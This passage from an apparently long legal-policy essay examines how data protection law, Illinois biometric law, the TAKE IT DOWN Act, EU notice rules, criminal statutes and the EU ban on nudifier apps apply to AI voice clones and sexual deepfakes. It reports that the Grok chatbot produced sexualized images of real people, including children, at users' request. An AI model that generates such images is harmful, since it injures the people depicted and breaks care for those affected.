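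The EU Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-492/23* (2025) sets out what a marketplace must do, as a controller, before it publishes an advertisement. The marketplace must identify advertisements containing sensitive data and check whether the advertiser is the person described. If not, it must refuse to publish unless the advertiser can show that person's explicit consent or another exception applies. It must also take measures to prevent other websites from copying these advertisements. The marketplace can't avoid these duties by relying on the rules that normally protect hosts from liability for what users post.

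That advertisement did not require AI, but it resembles the classmate case because someone used non-intimate photographs of a woman to make a false sexual claim about her. FRA's *CJEU Case C-492/23* quotes the judges' view that breaches are very likely where a marketplace lets people post anonymous advertisements about somebody else.

Commentators disagree about how far the ruling extends. Woods (2025), in *Image Rights and False Claims, Data Protection and Intermediary Immunity*, notes that the judges relied on features that many other platforms share, such as broad rights to reuse users' content and anonymous posting. Linklaters, in *Does Russmedia mean indeterminate liability for online platforms*, thinks the reasoning could cover ordinary posts. Hamburg's regulator also applies the ruling to social media but expects measures proportionate to the risk, according to Captain Compliance's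 *The EU's Top Court Just Redrew the Lines*. Tech Policy Press' *Seven arguments for limiting Russmedia's reach in European courts* collects reasons for a narrower reading, such as that only deeply harmful content was at issue, but finds little support for them in the judgment.

A platform can't find the sensitive posts without examining all of them. EU law forbids governments from requiring general monitoring, and Woods observes that the judges said these checks don't count as general monitoring but didn't explain why. Article 9 also covers political opinions, so a platform that applied it literally might refuse an ad in which a synthetic politician expresses a view. The GDPR requires countries to make exceptions for free expression, which ought to prevent such refusals, but the platform would have to judge each ad before anybody complained.

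The ruling meant that the Cluj woman's case could continue. The EU court interprets the law and leaves national judges to decide the dispute, so more than seven years after the advertisement she still had no final award. Copies on other sites remained the hardest part of her problem, as they would be for a girl whose picture had reached a pornographic site.

### ClothOff and Grok

ClothOff, the app behind the Almendralejo pictures, belongs to a company in the British Virgin Islands. In October 2025 the Italian regulator ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data. Liguori and Ciapparelli (2025), in *The Italian Data Protection Authority blocks ClothOff*, report that the company had no effective way to keep children off the service or stop users from uploading photos of children, and that the app's "Fake" watermark was barely visible. The order also mentions biometric data of the people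 in the photos, though the finding didn't depend on that data.

The GDPR can apply to companies outside the EU if they offer services to people inside it, so the Italian regulator was entitled to act. However, it may struggle to collect a fine from a company in the British Virgin Islands. The EU has since banned undressing apps, which gives regulators a simpler rule to enforce against such companies.

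Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, was easier for regulators to reach. In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X could ask it to undress people in ordinary photographs. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, puts the number of sexual abuse images of children at 23,000 or more. X has a European company in Dublin, so Ireland's regulator, the Data Protection Commission, leads for the whole EU. In February it opened an inquiry into whether X had a legal basis for processing the data, had built in data protection and had assessed the risks beforehand (Data Protection Commission, 2026). It did not list Article 9 among the provisions at issue. Britain's regulator, the ICO (2026), had begun investigating X and xAI two weeks earlier.

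No decision in either investigation appears to have been published. Canada was quicker, and BNN Bloomberg's *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law* (2026) reported its commissioner's finding in June. Even a large Irish fine would take a long time to collect. The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026) reports that the regulator has imposed about €4.5 billion in fines so far but has been paid barely €20 million, because a court must confirm each fine before it becomes payable.

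### What Clearview paid

Clearview AI, whose face-search engine serves police forces, is the clearest example of a company that regulators can fine but cannot force to pay. heise online's *Clearview* explains that because the company has no office in the EU, each country's regulator can act, but only for its own residents. Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022. The EDPB's *Dutch Supervisory Authority imposes a fine on Clearview* reports a Dutch fine of €30.5 million and four orders that carry further penalties. The four fines total €90.5 million.

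According to Solomon (2025), Clearview had paid none of these fines by April 2025 and apparently hadn't deleted Europeans' data. The company maintains that the GDPR doesn't apply to it because it has no customers or offices in the EU. The Dutch regulator was considering whether it could hold Clearview's managers personally liable, which might work better because managers may travel to countries where penalties can be enforced against them.

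Clearview settled in Illinois, where it couldn't argue that it was outside the law's territorial reach. Claims Journal's *Clearview AI Fined $33.7M by Dutch Data Protection Watchdog* (2024) reports lawyers' estimates that the deal could be worth more than $50 million. Clearview had little cash, so the people in its database got a claim to 23% of the company's value. This is an odd remedy because it gives people who object to the business a financial stake in its success.

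### Would the Digital Omnibus change this?

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Lawmakers separated the AI Act changes to pass them quickly, according to Addleshaw Goddard (2026), and the GDPR changes went into slower negotiations.

One of those changes could have weakened the first step in every argument above, because under the Commission's text, information would not be personal data for a company that had no reasonable means of identifying the person. A cloning website that received a nameless ten-second clip might then have argued that the GDPR didn't apply to it because it didn't know whose voice it was. A draft from the Council, which represents the EU's governments, appears to have dropped that change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). Lexgo's *The Digital Omnibus GDPR update* explains that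 the EU's data protection authorities had conditionally supported the package but firmly opposed parts of it.

The Commission also proposed to confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interests to develop and run AI, while giving people an unconditional right to object. That would make it easier to train a speech model on recordings without asking the speakers. It would do little to help a company that sells a clone of one narrator's voice, because the narrator's interest in not competing with a copy of themselves should still outweigh the company's interest in selling it. The narrator might also gain from the stronger right to object. The household exemption would stay unchanged.

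### Fixed damages in Illinois

Illinois's 2008 Biometric Information Privacy Act protects a short list of identifiers that includes a "voiceprint" and a "scan of hand or face geometry". A company must tell people in writing what it collects and why, get a written release, and publish a schedule for destroying the data. It may not sell or profit from the data. Anyone whose rights it violates can sue for $1,000, or $5,000 if the violation was intentional or reckless, plus legal fees. The state's highest court ruled in 2019 that plaintiffs don't have to show any harm beyond the violation itself.

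The act has no household exemption, since its definition of a private entity includes individuals, but it does exempt most banks. It also has no equivalent of Article 9's purpose test, so a company needs a written release to make a voiceprint whether it plans to use it to clone a voice or to check a password.

Whether the act covers voice cloning then depends on whether cloning involves a voiceprint, which the act doesn't define. An ordinary recording probably isn't one. In Biometric Update's *This biometric identifier is being recorded for training and quality purposes*, the lawyer Claypoole argued that the act could cover the capture and storage of voices, but the article cast doubt on that argument. The act expressly excludes photographs, though judges have allowed claims over face scans made from them.

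The numbers must also be able to identify someone. Clayton Zellmer had never used Facebook, but friends had uploaded pictures of him, and he sued over the "face signatures" the company made from them. A federal appeals court ruled against him in 2024 because those signatures couldn't identify a person who had no account. A speaker-recognition embedding would pass that test more easily. Software that edits a photograph directly, or continues a voice clip without first summarizing the speaker, might never create anything the Illinois act protects, so an undressing app built this way could escape liability under it.

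Fixed damages have produced large settlements. Facebook paid $650 million over its photo-tagging feature, and each of nearly 1.6 million claimants received about $400. Google paid $100 million over a similar feature. Potential damages became hard to defend after the state's highest court ruled in 2023 that every scan was a separate violation. White Castle, which had scanned employees' fingerprints for years, estimated that it might owe $17 billion. In 2024, legislators limited each person to one recovery for the same kind of collection.

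Recent lawsuits target companies that process speech. HireVue settled one over recorded job interviews. In December 2025, Katelin Cruz sued Fireflies.AI, alleging that its meeting assistant had made a voiceprint of her to identify speakers in its transcripts, though she had never opened an account. Neither case is about voice cloning. It is harder to determine whether biometric laws cover training a speech model on thousands of mixed voices, because the developer may never compute a separate voiceprint for any speaker.

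Texas has a similar law that only its attorney general can enforce. Meta agreed in 2024 to pay $1.4 billion under it, all of it to the state.

### How the five cases come out

| Case | Under the GDPR | Under the Illinois act |
|---|---|---|
| Phone call | The caller breaks the law, but somebody has to find him | The same problem, and only if the software made a voiceprint |
| Classmate | Applies once the image spreads; the pupil may get a reprimand or small fine | Possibly a claim against the app, if it scanned her face |
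| Narrator | A good claim against a company that sells the clone | A good claim if the software made a voiceprint |
| Soundalike | None unless the company used the person's recordings, which an access request may reveal | None unless the company made a voiceprint of the person |
| Satire | National exceptions for free expression, which may require clear labels | Little, because the act regulates scans and not jokes |

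As under the replica laws, only the person who was cloned can complain about the clone. The GDPR would help somebody in Deborah Del Mastro's position only if the caller had also misused her own data, such as her phone number. A European regulator could more easily pursue a bank that leaked the number than a caller in another country.

The Illinois act would not help any of the real people in these cases, because Illinois courts apply it only when the events happened mainly in the state. Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage live in New York, the Lancaster school is in Pennsylvania, and Del Mastro took the call in California. The GDPR, by contrast, protects an American narrator against a company based in Paris. Filing a complaint is free, so someone whose cloned voice appears in a European product should make an access request before paying a lawyer.

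## Removal duties, criminal offenses and bans on cloning tools

A girl whose classmates are sharing a fake nude of her needs it removed within days, but lawsuits take years, and the Spanish regulator took more than 18 months to reprimand one boy. Lawmakers have therefore added rules that don't depend on a private claim. Platforms must remove such pictures on request, prosecutors can charge the people who publish them, and since December 2, 2026 the EU has banned the software that makes them.

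### Forty-eight hours

The US Congress's *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) requires platforms to remove an intimate picture, real or AI-generated, within 48 hours of a valid request from the person in it, if that person never agreed to its publication. Platforms had a year to prepare, and the FTC began enforcing the requirement on May 19, 2026. According to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), the requirement applies broadly to websites and apps where users post their own material, and each violation can cost a platform $53,088.

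A valid removal request needs a signature, contact details, enough information to find the picture, and a short good-faith statement that the person shown didn't consent. That person doesn't have to prove the picture is fake, and a parent can file for a child.

Suppose a boy posts a fake nude of a girl on Instagram at 8 p.m. on Sunday, and her mother files a request at 8 p.m. on Monday. Instagram must act as soon as possible, but it has until 8 p.m. on Wednesday, three days after the post went up. By then, many of the pupils who would ever see the picture will have seen it, because online content peaks within 30 hours, according to *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024).

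The mother has to send a separate request to every platform that has a copy, and she can't report copies she can't find. Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes* points out that many of these pictures circulate in private groups and disappearing messages. The Act doesn't take the file off the boys' phones. The yearbook photo can also stay online because it isn't intimate.

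The Act borrows its definition of an intimate picture from a 2022 statute that covers only nudity and sexual acts, and many fakes show neither. A girl whose softball uniform is changed to a bikini in a photo may have no right under the Act to have the picture removed. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, studied about 50,000 public conversations from February and March 2026 in which Grok made an image on X. About 3% of the conversations produced a sexualized picture of a real person without consent, and 22.7% of the targets were private individuals. In these sexualizing conversations, users asked for a sexualized outfit 54.1% of the time and for less clothing or more nudity 42.2% of the time, with some asking for both.

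### Notices in Europe

The EU's Digital Services Act has a broader procedure with no fixed deadline. Under Article 16, anyone can report any kind of illegal content to a platform. The notice must give the content's exact location and, as Karttunen explains in *The Danish approach to copyright and deepfakes*, show precisely why it is illegal. The platform then has to decide in a timely and diligent way. If a notice makes clear that the content is illegal and the platform does nothing, the platform can lose its protection from liability.

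A schoolgirl in Madrid could explain in one sentence why a sexual fake of her is illegal, because sexual fakes of real children are banned throughout the EU. A German dubbing actor could cite the personality right that won Manfred Lehmann €4,000, but would have to convince a moderator that the voice is recognizable. A complaint about a soundalike would probably fail, since a moderator can't tell by listening where a voice came from. Denmark's bill would give people a simpler rule to cite, though Karttunen notes that platforms would have to block the imitation only in Denmark.

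### What platforms do with reports

The clearest test of removal predates the American removal duty. In 2024, Li and colleagues posted 50 AI-generated nude images of invented people on X, then reported 25 as nonconsensual nudity and 25 as copyright violations. X removed all 25 images reported for copyright within 25 hours and temporarily suspended the accounts that had posted them. In three weeks, it removed none of the other 25 and took no action against the accounts that had posted them.

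The test was small, covered one platform and used pictures that did not show real people, but a result of 25 to 0 is unlikely to be due to chance. At the time, American copyright law required platforms to act promptly on notices, while no federal law required them to remove intimate pictures. That is a good reason to expect the TAKE IT DOWN Act to change what large platforms do.

For most victims, copyright notices are a poor substitute. The photographer owns the copyright, so a victim could use a notice if the fake was made from her own selfie, but not if it was made from a yearbook photo someone else took. She would also have to give her full name and address in the notice.

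Small websites are slower than X was. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Law of One's Own*, studied copyright notices about intimate images and found that web hosts removed only 4% of the reported links within 48 hours. The sites reported most often in noncommercial requests were small. Google Search removed more than half of the noncommercial links from its results in the same time, which at least makes the images harder to find.

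Nobody appears to have repeated the X test since the American duty took effect. Indicator checked the reporting forms of 16 platforms in May 2026 and found some way to report a fake nude on all but one, Apple's App Store. That is progress, but having a form doesn't show that a platform acts on reports.

The FTC sent warning letters to 12 undressing sites that month, according to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 'nudify' websites to comply* (2026). In September the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) told victims to report any platform that misses the deadline. The agency doesn't appear to have brought a public case against a platform yet. Any penalty it wins would go to the government, and the Act doesn't let victims sue platforms themselves.

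European figures are also inconclusive. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (2026) compared the reports of eight large platforms with the EU's database of moderation decisions and found that several had reported far fewer actions on Article 16 notices than the database contained.

The European Commission opened an investigation of X over Grok in early 2026, and on December 3 Vergnolle was still discussing its possible outcome. X must assess the risks of its service every year, but none of its three reports so far assessed Grok, and one rated the spread of child abuse images a "low risk item". The Commission had already fined X €120 million for breaking transparency rules. The US government is backing Elon Musk's attempt to overturn that fine, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*.

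### How copies come back

The TAKE IT DOWN Act also requires platforms to make reasonable efforts to remove "known identical copies". Platforms find copies with hashes, which are short codes computed from a file. A cryptographic hash matches only exact copies, but a perceptual hash is based on roughly how a picture looks, so a slightly altered copy gets a similar code.

Suppose a perceptual hash is a string of 64 zeros and ones, and the platform treats two pictures as copies if at most 10 digits differ. If the digits of unrelated pictures agree only by chance, like coin tosses, two such pictures differ in 32 digits on average, and the chance that they differ in 10 or fewer is about 1 in 100 million. If a pupil crops the fake and adds a frame, and this changes 25 digits, the platform would have to allow 25 differences to catch the copy. About 5% of unrelated pictures would then match too,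 so with a million uploads a day, the platform would wrongly block about 50,000.

The FTC still recommends hashing, according to the National Law Review, and it works well against people who reshare an existing image. But it can't stop a pupil who kept the yearbook photo from generating a different nude, because the new image's hash won't match the old one.

### False reports

Like the NO FAKES bill, the Act gives platforms a reason to remove too much, because they face no penalty for removing a lawful picture in good faith. Suppose moderators are 99% sure that an adult performer consented to a nude. If the FTC penalized every mistake, leaving the picture up would have an expected cost of 0.01 × $53,088, or about $531, which is probably more than the picture earns the platform.

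Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, told Indicator that these incentives lead platforms to "shoot first, ask questions never". She worries most about sex workers, trans people and political speech. President Trump gave critics some support when he told Congress, "I'm going to use that bill for myself too". Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* adds that the Act does not guarantee uploaders an appeal or penalize requests made in bad faith.

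The Act covers very little political speech. Stacy Garrity's ad contains no nudity, so a request to remove it would be invalid, and a platform could safely ignore it. A mistaken removal also usually does less damage than leaving up a fake nude of a girl that is circulating at her school, although a performer who earns a living from nude pictures can lose real income. I think the 48-hour deadline is worth keeping, but Congress could copy two EU safeguards without slowing removal. One lets uploaders challenge a removal afterwards, and the other requires platforms to suspend people who frequently send plainly unfounded notices.

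### Why sexual images come first

Moderators can judge sexual images more easily than other clones. A moderator can see that a picture shows a naked person and only needs to ask that person whether they consented. The image does harm even if it fools nobody, so the moderator doesn't have to decide how convincing it is. To judge a voice clone, a moderator would have to recognize the voice, find out whether the speaker licensed it and decide whether the result is satire. Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage couldn't use the TAKE IT DOWN Act against Lovo, because it covers only visual material.

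A phone call leaves no post to report and no host to notify, so there was nothing to remove after Deborah Del Mastro's caller hung up. Her daughter could delete any of her own videos that the caller might have sampled, but those videos are lawful. The caller committed a crime regardless of how he produced the voice, because fraud and extortion were illegal long before cloning.

Mass calls are easier to trace. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the New Hampshire call that used a clone of Biden's voice, $6 million. In June 2025 a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of all criminal charges, even though he admitted ordering the call.

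### Making, sharing and threatening

The TAKE IT DOWN Act also makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish a sexual fake. If the fake shows an adult, prosecutors must prove that the publisher intended harm or caused it. If it shows a child, they must prove an intent to humiliate or harass the child or to arouse someone. Threatening to publish a fake is also a crime, so the law can reach a blackmailer who never posts it. Courts must order convicted publishers to compensate the victim, whether the picture is real or fake.

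*Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that the Act punishes distribution and not creation or possession. A man who makes nudes of a colleague and keeps them to himself therefore commits no offense under it. If she were a child, other federal and state laws could apply. Other countries draw the line elsewhere:

| Country | Sharing a sexual fake of an adult | Making one and keeping it | Clones that aren't sexual |
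|---|---|---|---|
| United States (the Act) | Up to 2 years | No offense | No offense |
| England and Wales | Up to 2 years | An offense since February 2026 | No specific offense |
| France | Up to 3 years if online | No specific offense | Up to 2 years if online, unless the fake is obvious or labeled |
| Italy | 1 to 5 years, if it causes harm | No specific offense | The same offense, which also covers voices |
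| South Korea | Up to 7 years | Up to 7 years | Offenses for election fakes |

France and Italy have extended their deepfake laws furthest beyond sexual images, as IP Helpdesk's *Denmark's proposed copyright rules on deepfakes* (2026) outlines. The French offense covers synthetic sound, even if the maker plays it to only one third party. A caller who cloned a daughter's voice to defraud her mother in Lyon would therefore commit an offense against the daughter as well as the mother. The daughter would have legal standing that American replica laws probably deny her, but the police would still have to find the caller. Garrity's ad would probably not be an offense in France, because the synthetic Shapiro says that AI made the ad.

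The best-known enforcement figures come from South Korea, where police caught 682 suspects in sexual deepfake cases in 2024. Of these, 548 (80%) were teenagers, including 104 who were under 14 and too young for criminal punishment. The figures count suspects, not convictions, and partly reflect a police campaign that year. Comparable counts for other countries are hard to find, partly because several of the offenses are so new. The Korean figures suggest that the classmate case is typical of the people police catch, and long prison terms are seldom appropriate for 14-year-olds.

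### Banning the software

A new amendment to the EU's AI Act bans companies from putting an AI system on the market to make sexual images of real people without consent, or from selling one without reasonable safeguards against this, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026). The ban applies before anyone has published a picture, and the safeguards rule can cover a general image generator like Grok. The ban also covers fake child abuse material. Fines go up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, and people can complain to an authority or go to court themselves, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*.

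*The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) found that nine of the ten most-visited undressing sites were still reachable from Germany and Italy on the morning the ban began. The sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. When the investigators uploaded an AI-generated photo to ten sites, none refused it on content grounds, and six showed a nude version for free. The photo showed no real person, so the test doesn't prove that any site broke the law. But the sites mostly rely on users ticking a box to say they have consent, as some voice-cloning services did when Consumer Reports tested them.

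Regulators may find it easier to act against the companies these sites depend on. ClothOff's owner is in the British Virgin Islands, but Apple, Google and Meta all have European offices. The Commission has asked them what they are doing about undressing apps on their services. Mantzarlis also found sites relying on Cloudflare and Google.

Cutting off a site can close it without ending the trade in sexual fakes. MrDeepfakes, a large forum for them, shut down within a week of the House passing the TAKE IT DOWN Act in April 2025, after a service provider dropped it. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tracked three other forums in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*. They used each forum's other pornographic sections to predict how many fakes would otherwise have appeared, and the actual number was higher. On one forum the rise began before MrDeepfakes closed, and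 better generators may explain part of the growth. The data end in September 2025, eight months before platforms had to remove anything, so they show that passing the law didn't scare users off, but not whether removal works.

A ban on selling software doesn't remove models that people have already downloaded. The AI Act generally doesn't cover people who use AI for personal purposes, so criminal law has to deal with a boy who makes a fake nude of a classmate on his own computer. In the United States, Minnesota has its own ban on undressing technology. Musk's company xAI has sued to block it, and Masnick (2026), who thinks people should shun such apps, argues that the law is so broad that it violates the First Amendment.

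Nobody has proposed a comparable EU ban on voice cloning tools, and it would be a bad idea. Undressing apps have few lawful uses, but voice cloning tools have lawful users such as the singer Randy Travis.

### Labels

The EU relies mainly on labels for other clones. Since August 2, 2026, people who publish deepfakes professionally have had to disclose that AI made or altered them, and AI systems have had to add marks that software can read, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Systems already on the market had until December 2 to add the marks, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*.

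Labels help most with political ads, because voters who know a clip is synthetic can discount it. Satirists can disclose the use of AI without spoiling the joke. A label doesn't help a schoolgirl whose classmates already know the picture of her is fake, and it doesn't compensate a narrator whose voice was cloned. A scammer who imitates a crying daughter won't label the call. A phone company could in principle check calls for the machine-readable mark, but the scammer can use a downloaded model that doesn't add one.
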